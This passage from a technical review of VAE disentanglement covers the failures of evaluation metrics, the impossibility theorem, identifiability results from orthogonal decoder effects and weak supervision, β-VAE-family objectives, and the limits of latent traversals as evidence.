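Other scores err in the opposite direction. A perfect encoder with one factor per axis had a MIG of about 0.8 when the factors were unrelated, which is already too low, and about 0.2 when their correlation reached 0.99. DCI disentanglement distinguished mixed encoders from perfect ones better than MCC did, but it dropped close to zero for any real degree of mixing, so slightly and severely mixed encoders received similar scores. R² hardly changed, but this stability is of limited use here because R² measures only whether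 the code contains the factors, and even the 45-degree model gets a perfect 1.

Watcharasupat and Lerch (2021), in *Evaluation of Latent Space Disentanglement in the Presence of Interdependent Attributes*, had already explained the fall in MIG and proposed a correction. If two attributes share information, a perfect axis for one must also carry information about the other, and MIG penalizes the encoder for this. When the second-best axis for attribute a belongs to another attribute b, their dependency-aware version divides the same gap by H(a | b), the information in a that b doesn't supply. If two one-bit attributes share 0.7 bits and each has a perfect axis, the gap is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 and the new divisor is also 0.3, so the score is 1.

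Watcharasupat and Lerch tried the new score on a VAE trained on recordings of single musical notes, with one axis trained to follow each note's brightness and another its depth. Both attributes depend heavily on the sound's spread of frequencies. The ordinary MIG stayed around 0.01 out of a possible 1, even though rank correlations showed that the axes followed their attributes well. The new score rose above 1, which should be its maximum. Watcharasupat and Lerch attributed this to errors in estimating entropy and to the fact that entropy can be negative for continuous quantities, and they left the problem for later work.

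The repair makes comparisons between datasets fairer, since a MIG of 0.3 may be poor for independent attributes and perfect for related ones. It changes little within a single dataset. The new score was almost proportional to the old one throughout the paper's training run, because only the divisor differs. The divisor also approaches zero as the attributes become nearly identical, so small errors in the gap can produce large errors in the score. A perfect value would mean only that the axes are as separate as the attributes are in the data. A user may want a brighter note of the same depth, which the data seldom contain, and the score doesn't measure how the decoder would respond to that request.

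Yao, Huang and colleagues (2025) use a different kind of score, called T-MEX, in *The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?*. For each axis and factor, they test statistically whether the two are still related once all the other factors are known. They then count how many results differ from the pattern the encoder is supposed to have. An axis for size passes even if large shapes are usually blue, because it has no further connection with colour once the size is known. In Joshi and colleagues' experiments, a perfect encoder received a nearly perfect T-MEX score at every level of correlation. However, the test requires values for all the factors at once, which collections of real photographs rarely include.

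### Lost factors, spare axes and random codes

A good score should fall when factors are missing from the code. Joshi and colleagues started with ten independent factors and removed them from the code one by one, leaving the rest perfectly encoded. MCC was still 1.0 with nine of the ten gone, because it averages only over the axis-factor pairs it can form, and the one remaining axis matched its factor exactly. R² fell in proportion, to about 0.1, and MIG also declined.

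Joshi and colleagues give two conflicting accounts of how DCI disentanglement responds to lost factors. In their summary and a mathematical proof, the score stays perfect with nine factors lost, because a missing factor gives no axis any importance and so drops out of the average. But they describe the score as declining steadily in their experiment. The proof concerns unlimited data. With 1,000 samples, a regression model may find some spurious importance for a factor it can't predict, which might explain the decline. On either account, DCI's informativeness score would reveal the loss, which is a good reason to report all three DCI scores.

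A code can leave out a factor without losing information if the other factors determine it. R² and DCI correctly stayed near 1 when the missing factor was always the cube of another, but every score wrongly penalised the omission when the missing factor depended on two others together, as voltage depends on current and resistance.

VAEs commonly have the opposite problem, more axes than factors. Joshi and colleagues mixed five factors into a growing number of axes, so that no axis held just one factor. DCI disentanglement still rose from about 0.42 to about 0.80 as the number of axes grew from 1.5 to 10 times the number of factors. A larger model could therefore appear better disentangled than a smaller one when both are equally mixed. By contrast, when several axes jointly held each factor and no axis held two, MCC fell from about 0.85 to 0.65 as the number of axes per factor grew from two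 to ten, although every factor could still be recovered exactly.

Finally, they scored codes of pure noise, unrelated to any factor. A sound score would be close to zero. MCC depended on the ratio of axes to samples:

| Axes per sample | MCC of random codes, with as many axes as factors |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 0.3 |
| 0.2 | about 0.5 |
| 0.5 | about 0.83 |
| 1.0 | about 0.95 |

With few samples, some axis will correlate with any given factor by chance, and MCC uses the pairing with the highest correlations. Joshi and colleagues derive an approximate minimum of √(2 log m / n) for this effect, with m axes and n samples, when axes far outnumber factors. In the same conditions, DCI disentanglement rose moderately, while R², computed on samples not used to fit the regression, stayed near zero.

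### Where the scores remain usable

Joshi and colleagues set out conditions for relying on the scores. They consider MCC, DCI and R² all reliable when the factors are independent, there are as many axes as factors, and there are plenty of samples. They prefer R² when factors are correlated, and advise using several scores together when there are more axes than factors, since no score is reliable for every kind of code. They also recommend always scoring a random encoder of the same size, so that readers can see how much of a result is due to chance.

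Much of the published work on VAEs comes fairly close to these conditions. The factors in dSprites and 3D Shapes are independent. A model with ten axes scored on 10,000 pictures has an axis-to-sample ratio of 0.001, far below the 0.1 at which Joshi and colleagues begin to distrust MCC. Ten axes are about twice as many as these datasets have factors, and with twice as many axes as factors, MCC and DCI still separated mixed codes from unmixed ones. The scores are therefore probably adequate for ranking models on such benchmarks, but much less so for photographs or music, where attributes are correlated.

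This reassurance is limited because the study did not cover discrete factors, such as shape, or encoders that output a distribution, as a VAE's does. Joshi and colleagues also built their encoders by formula, so their results show which errors are possible, but not how often trained models produce them.

### From a high score to a generated picture

None of the eight measures uses the decoder, so a VAE with perfect scores would keep them even if its decoder were replaced with one that draws a grey square for every code. Ziogas, Al Shehhi and colleagues (2026), in *Variational decomposition autoencoding improves disentanglement of latent representations*, trained networks for speech that have an encoder but no decoder, and so can't generate sound. They rated these networks on DCI, modularity and interventional robustness, and report better disentanglement than VAEs on simulated speech.

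A high score describes the encoder, so it applies to the output only if the decoder reverses the encoder on the codes a user will try. If it does, and the factors and sample size suit the score, a high score is good evidence that moving along the size axis will change size but not colour.

Even with a faithful decoder, a high average score may hide a failure on the one factor a user cares about. A MIG of 0.9 over ten factors could mean that nine have perfect axes and the tenth, size, has no dedicated axis. The scores for individual factors are more useful than the average to anyone interested in a specific attribute.

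Some scores also don't measure whether a control is predictable. Mutual information doesn't depend on order, so an axis that runs from small to large to medium can have a perfect MIG, and it can also score well on DCI with decision trees. SAP and MCC would drop because they require a linear or at least monotonic relation. A rank correlation between the axis and its attribute is better than MIG or DCI for judging a slider.

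A model with a low score can still give good control. Eastwood and Williams' models spread the teapot's direction, which runs round a circle, over several axes. This lowers completeness, but a user could turn the teapot by moving those axes together. Finding out whether trained models with higher scores tend to give better control requires measuring the generated output as well as the codes.

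## Theory on when training can align latent axes with concepts

A VAE's training objective has no terms for size, shape or colour, so there is no obvious reason for training to give each of them its own axis. No method can guarantee this for unlabelled data in general. Guarantees exist under further assumptions about how concepts affect pictures, or when the training data include labels, comparisons or suitable pairs.

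### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues, in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved the negative result for any two or more independent factors that have a probability density. Infinitely many invertible functions mix such factors so that every output coordinate depends on every factor, yet leave their joint distribution unchanged.

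The proof builds these functions in three steps. Suppose size and colour are independent, and each is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1.

1. Turn each factor into a standard normal by matching percentiles. A size of 0.84 lies above 84% of all sizes, so it becomes 1, which lies above 84% of a standard normal distribution. A colour of 0.5 becomes 0.
2. Rotate the pair, here by 45 degrees. Independent standard normals have the same joint distribution after any rotation. The pair (1, 0) becomes (0.71, −0.71).
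3. Match percentiles in reverse to return to the original scale. The result is (0.76, 0.24).

If the size rises to 0.98 while the colour stays at 0.5, the mixed code changes from (0.76, 0.24) to (0.93, 0.07), so both coordinates depend on size. Across the dataset, however, the two mixed coordinates are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, just as size and colour are.

A decoder could reverse the three steps on this mixed code and draw a shape with the resulting size and colour. It would generate the same pictures, with the same frequencies, as a decoder with one axis for size and one for colour. A method that learns only from the pictures therefore cannot tell which of the two codes is right, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that even infinitely many pictures would not help. When the factors are already normal, the rotation alone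 is enough, as in the model with rotated axes. The percentile steps extend the argument to other distributions.

The result builds on work in independent component analysis (ICA), a method for recovering independent signals from mixtures of them, such as separate voices from the recordings of several microphones. If each mixture is a weighted sum of the signals, they can be recovered as long as at most one is normally distributed. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that this no longer holds when the mixing can be any nonlinear function. Locatello and colleagues describe their theorem as consistent with that finding, and say the new part is the explicit construction of an alternative set of latent variables in which the original ones are completely mixed.

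Under the theorem, no method trained only on unlabelled pictures can recover the factors for every process that might have produced them. Training may still be more likely to end at some codes than at others, and the factors of a particular dataset may still be recoverable. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success needs two kinds of bias: the method has to favour some codes, and those codes have to match the factors in the data. Their theorem covers only independent factors, although they expect a similar result for dependent ones.

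The theorem also means that good random samples are no evidence that a user can control individual concepts. The two decoders above produce indistinguishable samples when all the axes vary, but in only one does a single axis control size.

### Why independent noise favours particular axes

VAEs align their axes with factors more often than this result might suggest. *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* (2021) notes that β-VAEs consistently isolate factors on individual axes, even though any rotation of the code leaves the objective unchanged with the usual prior.

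Raising β does not resolve the puzzle by itself. Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, showed that when the prior and the encoder's clouds are both normal, the β-VAE objective is equivalent, after a rescaling of the code, to

ELBO + ½(β − 1) log |S(x)|,

where S(x) is the covariance matrix of the cloud for picture x and |S(x)| is its determinant, which grows with the cloud's volume. A β above 1 therefore rewards larger clouds, which overlap more. Rotating a cloud doesn't change its volume, so with a prior that looks the same in every direction the objective is indifferent between a size axis and a diagonal that mixes size with colour.

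This conclusion assumes that the clouds can rotate along with the code. Mathieu and colleagues allow S(x) to be any covariance matrix. In the standard VAE, the encoder outputs one standard deviation per axis and the noise on each axis is independent, so a cloud can stretch along the axes but can't tilt. In *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) proved that rotating the code doesn't change the ELBO if any covariance matrix is allowed, and pointed out that the proof fails for the standard VAE. The title says "by Accident" because they assume that designers restricted the noise mainly for convenience.

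For example, suppose that with size and colour on separate axes, the ideal cloud for some picture has a standard deviation of 0.1 for size and 0.5 for colour. If we rotate the code by 45 degrees, the ideal cloud becomes a narrow ellipse along a diagonal. An encoder that can tilt its clouds can match this ellipse, so its ELBO stays the same. With independent noise, the best an encoder can do is a round cloud with a standard deviation of 0.14 on both axes, which lowers the ELBO by 0.96 nats. If the ideal cloud were round, the rotation would not change the ELBO for either encoder, so independent noise would not favour one pair of axes over another.

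The ideal cloud's shape depends on the decoder, and it is narrow in directions where a small step changes the picture a lot. An axis's effect at a given code can be described by how fast each pixel changes as the code moves along that axis. This list of rates is a column of the decoder's Jacobian, its matrix of partial derivatives. Two axes have orthogonal effects if multiplying their rates pixel by pixel and adding the products gives zero. When every pair of axes has orthogonal effects, the ideal cloud lines up with the axes (apart from a correction for the decoder's curvature), and independent noise can reproduce it.

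Rolínek and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a decoder that turns two latent values into three output values:

(x, y) → (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y)

Noise on x and y causes an average squared error of 50σₓ² + 3σᵧ², where 50 and 3 are the squared lengths of the two effects. The KL penalty limits how far training can reduce the noise, and for precise axes the penalty depends mainly on the product σₓσᵧ. If that product is 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5. The encoder reaches it by putting less noise on x, the more influential axis. After the axes are rotated by 45 degrees, the squared lengths become 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error with the same product is about 52.4.

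More generally, the error depends on the product of the two effects' lengths. Rotating the code doesn't change the area of the parallelogram that the effects span, and for a given area, the product of the side lengths is smallest when the sides are perpendicular. The original axes in this example are close to perpendicular, so the best rotation would lower the error only slightly, to about 23.2.

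The argument treats every axis as either precise or unused. Rolínek and colleagues checked this assumption on five datasets, where the simplified penalty stayed within 3% of the true one for more than 90% of training. They also trained a β-VAE on dSprites with and without the restriction to independent noise. The model scored 0.33 on a variant of MIG with the restriction and 0.12 without it. Without the restriction, the decoder's axes were also almost as far from orthogonal as those of a random decoder.

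A more recent experiment supports the same explanation. In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) replaced the encoder's normal distributions with more flexible ones produced by a normalizing flow, a network that reshapes a simple distribution through invertible steps. They kept the architecture, training procedure and prior the same. Average DCI disentanglement over ten runs fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3D Shapes and from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites. If pressure towards independent axes were enough, the flexible model should have done at least as well, since it can match the prior more closely.

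### How far the explanation reaches

Rolínek and colleagues rely on a local, linear approximation of the decoder. Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, derived the preference for nonlinear decoders in the limit where the assumed pixel noise goes to zero. With the best possible encoder, the ELBO then approaches

log p(x) − [Σₖ log ‖cₖ‖ − log |J|],

where cₖ is the effect of axis k, ‖cₖ‖ is its length and |J| is the absolute determinant of the Jacobian. The bracket is zero when the effects are orthogonal and positive otherwise. The loss of 0.96 nats in the earlier example is a penalty of this kind.

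In the same limit, the encoder's mean converges to the inverse of the decoder, so a score computed on the encoder would also describe the decoder, at least for the codes of real pictures.

The derivation assumes an encoder of unlimited flexibility and as many latent axes as pixels, which no practical image model has. Reizinger and colleagues nevertheless found the predicted behaviour in an ordinary VAE trained on pictures of simple shapes that varied in horizontal and vertical position, size and colour. Each factor correlated with a latent axis at 0.93 or higher. They left out shape, because it is discrete, and rotation, because of symmetries, and they gave the prior the same type of distribution as the true factors. In a separate test on synthetic data, recovery got worse when they changed the generating process so that the factors' effects were no longer orthogonal.

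Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, gives an exact condition for the best clouds at any noise level:

Σₓ⁻¹ = I + (1/βσ²) E[JᵀJ − (x − d(z))ᵀH]

Here Σₓ is the covariance of the cloud for picture x, σ² is the assumed pixel variance, d is the decoder, H contains its second derivatives, and E averages over the cloud. JᵀJ is diagonal when the effects are orthogonal. Independent noise makes the left side diagonal, so it favours decoders for which the right side is diagonal too. But the right side involves an average and a sum of two terms, so overlaps between effects in one part of the cloud could cancel those in another, or the curvature term could offset them. Independent noise therefore encourages orthogonal effects but does not enforce them at every code. β and σ² appear only as a product, so in this condition increasing β is equivalent to increasing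 the assumed pixel variance.

Allen calls a model disentangled if the distribution of its generated pictures splits into independent one-dimensional factors, each controlled by one axis. He proves that, apart from negligible exceptions, this happens exactly when the axes have orthogonal effects on the decoder's output and the strength of each effect does not depend on the other axes.

The second condition is stricter than control requires. In the running example, changing the colour of a large shape alters more pixels than changing the colour of a small one, so the strength of the colour axis depends on size. A decoder with a perfect size axis and a perfect colour axis would therefore fail Allen's definition, even though it would give a user full control over both properties.

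In *Disentangling Disentanglement*, a blog post on the same work, Allen asks why VAEs don't disentangle more reliably if their objective favours it. The theory suggests some reasons. The objective favours disentanglement only on average, and less so when two factors affect the pixels about equally strongly. The derivations also describe how axes change pixels but don't link those changes to concepts.

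*Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that this last point explains nearly all disentanglement. It attributes disentanglement to the distances between pictures under the reconstruction loss, which happen to correlate with the factors that dataset designers chose, and denies that the regularisation term or special algorithmic choices are responsible. The experiments with flexible clouds count against that denial, because the scores fell even though the pictures stayed the same. But the claim about distances fits the impossibility theorem well, since independent noise gives the method a bias and the pixel distances determine whether that bias suits the data.

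### When orthogonal effects determine the factors

A preference for orthogonal effects guarantees nothing if some mixed codes have orthogonal effects as well. In 2022, Reizinger and colleagues could report only that the requirement excluded some well-known mixed solutions and that identifiability had been proved for special cases. Simon and colleagues have now proved that orthogonal effects, with further conditions, determine the factors. Their conditions are:

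- **Invertibility and smoothness.** Each picture corresponds to one setting of the factors, and the function from factors to pictures is analytic, meaning that its behaviour near any one point fixes it everywhere.
- **Orthogonal effects.** At every setting, different factors change the picture in orthogonal directions. The learned model has to satisfy this too.
- **No purely joint variation.** Suppose two models explain the same data. At each point, the directions in which one model's axes act are a rotated version of the other's. If this rotation stays constant, to every order, as the factors vary one at a time, it must also stay constant when they vary together.
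- **A condition on the distribution of the factors.** Either the factors are independent, at most one of them is normal, and their effects remain distinct at the extremes of their ranges, or the factors have bounded ranges and every combination of values within those ranges is possible.

Under these conditions, any two models that generate the same distribution of pictures have the same axes, except that the axes may be reordered, stretched or reversed. This result describes the generating function, so it applies directly to control. A decoder that met the conditions and fitted the data perfectly would have consistent and restrictive axes, but the user would still need a calibration curve for each axis.

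The last condition allows factors to be correlated, whereas the impossibility theorem and most earlier guarantees assume independent factors. For example, most large shapes can be blue, but the guarantee no longer holds if large red ones cannot occur.

Simon and colleagues use the position of a ball on a field to explain why this condition is needed. We can describe the position by the distance along each side of the field, or by the distance and direction from the centre. In both descriptions, the two values have orthogonal effects, since moving away from the centre is always perpendicular to moving around it. On a rectangular field, however, only the first description allows every combination of its two values, because the largest possible distance from the centre depends on the direction.

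The proof for dependent factors uses the edges of this range. It first stretches each factor so that the possible settings fill a box. The function that translates one model's code into the other's then maps the box onto itself, sending faces to faces, edges to edges and corners to corners. Along an edge, the rotation between the two models can therefore only swap or reverse axes. It can't jump from one such arrangement to another, so it stays constant along the edge. All the edges that meet at a corner share the rotation at that corner, so the rotation doesn't change as any single factor moves away from the corner. The condition on joint variation rules out a change when several factors move together, and analyticity extends the result from the corner to the whole box.

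When the factors are independent, allowing at most one of them to be normal removes a remaining ambiguity, the same one as in linear ICA. In the model with rotated axes, both the axes and the original factors, size and colour, are independent standard normals. If equal steps in size and colour also change the pixels by equal amounts, in perpendicular directions, then so do equal steps along the rotated axes. Neither the distribution nor the geometry then distinguishes size and colour from the two mixtures. If both factors were uniform instead, their possible values would fill a square, and the rotation would make the coordinates dependent, because near a corner of the tilted square, fixing one coordinate limits the other to a narrow range. A single normal factor causes no difficulty, because a rotation that mixes it with a non-normal factor also creates dependence.

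Simon and colleagues tested the theorem by training 720 normalizing flows on synthetic data with three, six or nine factors, some independent and some strongly dependent. Flows trained without a constraint fitted the data well but failed to recover the factors. Adding a penalty for overlapping effects greatly improved recovery, often making it nearly perfect, and worked about as well for dependent factors as for independent ones. The data satisfied the assumptions by design, so these runs confirm that the method can find the solution when the theorem applies. Enforcing orthogonality efficiently in models with many dimensions remains an open problem.

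### Whether human concepts have orthogonal effects

Simon and colleagues treat orthogonality as part of the definition of a concept, not as a property to verify in a given dataset. This makes the theorem cleaner, but a user who wants a size slider already has a concept in mind, and whether its effects are orthogonal is an empirical question.

Several concepts in simple pictures have nearly orthogonal effects on the pixels. Enlarging a shape changes pixels along its outline, while recolouring it mostly changes the interior. Moving a white square to the right brightens pixels at its right edge and darkens pixels at its left edge. Enlarging it brightens pixels at both edges, so the products of the two effects cancel when summed over the image. dSprites and 3D Shapes contain factors like these, which may be one reason VAEs do comparatively well on them.

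Other concepts have heavily overlapping effects. In a photograph of a face, stronger lighting and lighter skin brighten many of the same pixels. The effects of separate axes for lighting and skin tone would be far from orthogonal. A model constrained to orthogonal effects would have to replace at least one of these axes, perhaps with one axis for overall brightness and another for a correction to it. The theorem would then guarantee recovery of these substitute factors rather than the original pair.

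People can describe the same variation in rectangles by width and height or by size and elongation. Widening a rectangle moves only its vertical edges and making it taller moves only its horizontal ones, so these effects are always orthogonal. Enlarging it moves all four edges outwards, while elongating it moves one pair outwards and the other inwards. These effects are orthogonal only for a square, where their overlaps cancel. Training that favours orthogonal effects should therefore tend to learn width and height, even if the user would rather have a size slider.

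Allen explains that when the decoder is linear and the axes differ in strength, independent noise leaves a single solution, up to order and sign, out of the infinitely many rotations that would otherwise be equally good. The axes of that solution are the principal components, the directions in which the pictures vary most. Higgins and colleagues pointed out that these generally don't line up with the factors.

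Shape is outside the theorem's scope for another reason. It is a discrete factor, so it has no rate of change whose direction could be orthogonal to anything.

### Guarantees from weak supervision

Extra information in the training data can replace these assumptions about pixels. The impossibility theorem depends on two codes that generate exactly the same data. Suppose the data come in pairs of pictures that differ only in size. The pictures in each pair differ on one axis in the disentangled code but on both axes in the mixed code, so a model that has to generate such pairs by changing a single axis cannot use the mixed code.

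Shu and colleagues proved guarantees for three kinds of supervision: labels for size, pairs of pictures that share a size but otherwise vary freely, and pairs marked to show which shape is larger. For each kind, the model has to reproduce the joint distribution of the pictures and the extra information, using its size axis in place of the true size. If it matches that distribution exactly, its size axis is consistent. A user could then fix that axis and get shapes of one size, even though nobody had labelled colour or shape.

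None of the three ways of supervising size makes the size axis restrictive. A decoder could always draw the size z₁, but set the colour to z₂ when z₁ is positive and to −z₂ when it is negative. If z₂ is distributed symmetrically around zero, the pictures and their size labels still have exactly the right joint distribution. Yet when a user enlarges a small blue shape until z₁ passes zero, the shape turns red. Any of the three is enough for generating large shapes from scratch, but it doesn't stop edits to size from changing a picture's other properties.

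Training on pairs that differ only in size guarantees that moving the size axis changes nothing else, because the remaining axes must together determine everything except size. Alternatively, a designer can supervise every factor, which makes all the axes consistent and therefore also restrictive.

These methods require someone to know which factor each label or pair concerns. *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Locatello, Poole and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement. It considered pairs in which some unrecorded factors change and the rest stay the same, as in two nearby frames of a video. The paper proved that such pairs can identify independent factors if the number of changes is known and the set of changed factors varies enough from pair to pair. If size and colour always changed together, for example, no pair could separate them. The paper's practical method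 doesn't need to know how many factors changed. It compares the encoder's distributions for the two pictures on each axis, treats the axes where they differ least as unchanged, and gives both pictures the same distribution on those axes.

*Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (Muñoz-Gil, Nautrup and colleagues, 2026) uses experiments on a physical system as the extra information. In the paper's example, an object has a mass and an electric charge. One experiment measures the gravitational force on the object, which depends only on its mass, and another measures the force in an electric field, which depends only on its charge. The model has to predict the result of each experiment, or of both together, from as few latent values as possible.

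A code that stores the mass and the sum of mass and charge contains all the information, but predicting the electric force from it takes two values, where one should be enough. The minimal codes store a function of the mass on one axis and a function of the charge on the other. Muñoz-Gil and colleagues prove that in any minimal code, the latent values shared by several experiments are separate from the rest. The result depends on which experiments the data include. If the experiments only measure the electric force together with gravity, the code with the sum is also minimal, and only the mass is guaranteed to be separate. Two properties that always appear in the same experiments would also remain mixed.

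To look for minimal codes, they built a VAE with two encoders. One takes the observation and outputs the means of the latent values. The other takes the identity of the experiment being run and outputs their variances, so that training can add enough noise to hide any value the experiment doesn't need. They give a heuristic argument and numerical evidence that training reaches a minimal code, but they don't prove it.

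The decoder in this model predicts the results of experiments. In the shape-drawing example, the experiments might measure a shape's area and hue, and under the theorem, the code would separate size from colour. A second decoder that drew pictures from that code could still mix the two, for the same reasons that a disentangled encoder doesn't guarantee a disentangled decoder. Shu and colleagues' guarantees are more useful for control in this respect because they apply to the generated pictures, though only if the model matches the data exactly.

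## Experiments with unsupervised training

Most experiments on disentangled VAEs use neither labels nor pairs. Researchers train on ordinary collections of pictures with a modified objective, then check whether concepts end up on separate axes. The impossibility theorem means no such objective can work for every dataset, but one might still work reliably on the kinds of pictures people care about.

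### Three parts of the prior penalty

β-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in *Beta-VAE* (2017), maximises

E[log p(x | z)] − β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

and differs from the ordinary ELBO only in the factor β. Hoffman and Johnson had already split the average KL penalty into the information that codes carry about their pictures and the mismatch between the aggregate posterior and the prior. Chen and colleagues split the mismatch again. If the prior has independent axes, the average penalty equals

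I(x; z) + KL(q(z) ‖ ∏ⱼ q(zⱼ)) + Σⱼ KL(q(zⱼ) ‖ p(zⱼ)).

The middle term is the total correlation, which measures dependence between axes. It compares the aggregate posterior with what it would be if each axis kept its own distribution but were independent of the others. It is 0.83 nats for two standard normal axes with a correlation of 0.9, and zero for independent axes. The last term adds up how far each axis's own distribution is from a standard normal.

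Chen and colleagues attribute β-VAE's success to its penalty on total correlation, a measure of dependence between the latent variables. But this penalty isn't enough to identify concepts, because the model with axes rotated by 45 degrees also has a total correlation of zero. Something else, such as the encoder's independent noise, has to favour the size axis over the diagonal.

### Why a larger β costs detail

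β-VAE also multiplies the penalty on information, so a larger β makes it more expensive for a code to record anything about its picture. A linear decoder makes the cost easy to calculate. Suppose differences in colour contribute a variance of 100 to the pixels, differences in size contribute 9 in a perpendicular direction, and the assumed noise variance is 1. In the best linear β-VAE, a factor that contributes variance λ keeps a fraction 1 − β/λ of its strength in the reconstruction, and it vanishes once β reaches λ.

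At β = 1, reconstructions reproduce 99% of a shape's deviation from the average colour and 89% of its deviation from the average size. At β = 4, the figures are 96% and 56%. At β = 10, they are 90% and 0%, so every shape comes out at average size and no axis can control size. *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) also attributes the poorer reconstructions to information lost in a narrow code.

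In *Disentangling by Factorising*, Kim and Mnih point out that this loss of information eventually harms disentanglement too, because a code with too little information can't represent the factors. The best β is therefore above 1, but not too far above, and it gives worse reconstructions than an ordinary VAE.

One response, AnnealedVAE, replaces the penalty with γ|KL − C|, where C is a target for the KL term that starts at zero and grows during training. At first the code can hold only the factor that improves reconstruction most, which would be colour in the example above, and size can be added later. This is intended to make the model encode factors learned at different times on different axes.

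### Penalties on dependence alone

Another response is to leave the penalty on information as it was and raise only the penalty on dependence. Chen and colleagues' β-TCVAE and Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE both do this. The objectives give the three parts of the penalty these weights:

| Method | Information about the picture | Dependence between axes | Each axis's distance from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
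| Ordinary VAE | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| β-VAE | β | β | β |
| β-TCVAE | 1 | β | 1 |
| FactorVAE | 1 | 1 + γ | 1 |

A β-TCVAE with β = 6 and a FactorVAE with γ = 5 have the same objective in theory, but they estimate the total correlation differently. The total correlation depends on the aggregate posterior, and therefore on every image in the dataset.

β-TCVAE estimates it from small batches. A code is usually probable under the cloud of the picture it came from and very improbable under most other clouds, so a random batch that missed its own picture would badly underestimate q(z). Chen and colleagues therefore make sure that the batch includes that picture, and reweight the sum to allow for the size of the dataset. The resulting estimate is biased, but it needs no extra network.

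FactorVAE instead shuffles the codes in a batch, randomly reassigning each axis's values among the pictures independently of the other axes. A shuffled code might combine the size value of a large red heart with the colour value of a small blue square. If the axes are independent, shuffled codes are indistinguishable from real ones. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them apart and outputs a probability D that a code is real. The average of log(D/(1 − D)) over real codes then estimates the total correlation. When the discriminator cannot distinguish the codes, D is 0.5 and the estimate is zero.

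Kim and Mnih note that an encoder that maps every image to the same distribution, the prior, has perfectly independent latent dimensions and so a total correlation of zero, but its code is useless because it records nothing about the image. Researchers disagree about whether penalizing the information the code carries about the image helps or hurts. Kim and Mnih argue that increasing this penalty is neither necessary nor desirable. Chen and colleagues removed it and saw no significant difference, and *Disentangling Granularity* (2025) still describes its role in disentangling as controversial.

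*Variational Inference of Disentangled Latent Concepts from Unlabeled Observations* (Kumar, Sattigeri and Balakrishnan, 2017) introduces a simpler approach, DIP-VAE. It keeps the ordinary ELBO and adds a penalty on covariances, which are easy to compute from a batch. The covariance matrix of the sampled codes is the sum of the average covariance of the encoder's output distributions and the covariance of their means. Because the noise on each axis is independent, any correlation between axes comes from the means. DIP-VAE-I pushes the covariance matrix of the means towards the identity matrix, so the mean on every axis has to vary. DIP-VAE-II pushes the covariance matrix of the sampled codes towards the identity, a target that an unused axis can meet with noise alone.

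Kumar and colleagues recommend DIP-VAE-II when there are more axes than factors, because forcing every axis to carry information may split one concept across several axes. They also report samples about as good as an ordinary VAE's and much better than those of β-VAE, whose published experiments used β between 4 and 250. However, covariance does not detect every dependence. For example, if one axis held the deviation from average size and another held the square of that deviation, their covariance would be zero for any symmetric distribution of sizes, even though the first axis determines the second.

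Chen and colleagues compared several methods on dSprites and synthetic 3D faces. β-TCVAE had the highest median MIG, though the worse half of its runs could still score poorly. Its ELBO also fell less than β-VAE's as β increased. FactorVAE's objective is equivalent to β-TCVAE's, but with fully connected networks it did worse than β-VAE on dSprites, so the objective was evidently only part of what determined the result. Chen and colleagues chose β for the comparison using MIG, which requires labels that a user with unlabelled images wouldn't have.

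### Traversal pictures as evidence

Much of the early evidence consisted of pictures rather than scores. A typical figure shows traversals, with one row per latent axis, so it shows the decoder's output, which the scores don't measure.

Chen and colleagues published such figures for pictures of chairs and for CelebA, a set of celebrity face photographs. On chairs, β-VAE had axes for viewing direction, size, backrest and leg style, but the leg-style axis didn't change every chair in the same way. β-TCVAE also had axes for the chair's material and the rotation of a swivel chair's legs. On faces, Chen and colleagues named 15 attributes that β-TCVAE had learned without labels, including baldness, face width and skin colour.

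Traversals can reveal failures that a score does not show. For example, the β-VAE that scored 100% on dSprites did not represent orientation, and its reconstructions and traversals show shapes that never rotate.

Success is harder to establish with a traversal, because each row of pictures starts from one code and shows only whether the change was clean for that shape. With the earlier decoder, in which z₁ makes hearts larger but squares smaller, a traversal starting from a heart would look like perfect size control. Only a second row, starting from a square, would reveal the problem. A traversal is therefore better evidence for restrictiveness than for consistency, and only near its starting code.

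The results also depend on the range of the traversal. Chen and colleagues moved some of their face axes up to six standard deviations from the mean to test whether they could exaggerate one attribute without changing others. β-VAE did poorly at generating complete baldness or a very narrow face, while β-TCVAE could generate both. This wider range is useful for editing, where the user can move an axis as far as necessary. But a draw from a standard normal exceeds six only about once in a billion times, so results at these extremes give almost no information about ordinary random samples.

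Some of the face attributes also share an axis. According to Chen and colleagues' captions, a moustache shares an axis with glasses, and a smile shares one with shadow. For some attributes, they show only one direction along the axis. Seen only from the middle outwards, the moustache half of an axis looks like a dedicated moustache control. But a user couldn't use that axis to give a face both a moustache and glasses, because the two are at opposite ends.

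Traversals are even weaker evidence when researchers choose which runs to show. Suppose one training run in ten produces a latent dimension that changes only size. A researcher who trains 20 models has an 88% chance of getting at least one such run, and can truthfully publish its traversal. The traversal shows that such a model exists, but a user who trains one model has a 10% chance of getting one. Higgins and colleagues (2017) suggested choosing β by visual inspection when labels are unavailable, so the same kind of picture could be used both to tune a model and to show that it worked.

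Disentanglement scores may also conflict with each other and with how people judge traversals. In *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) show traversals of two models trained on 3D Shapes that look about equally good. The FactorVAE has a MIG of 0.66 and the DIP-VAE-I 0.33, but the DIP-VAE-I scores higher on DCI disentanglement, at 0.94 against 0.77. Judging by eye, the researchers thought the DIP-VAE-I might be slightly better, because object shape wasn't quite constant along one of the FactorVAE's axes.

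### Twelve thousand models

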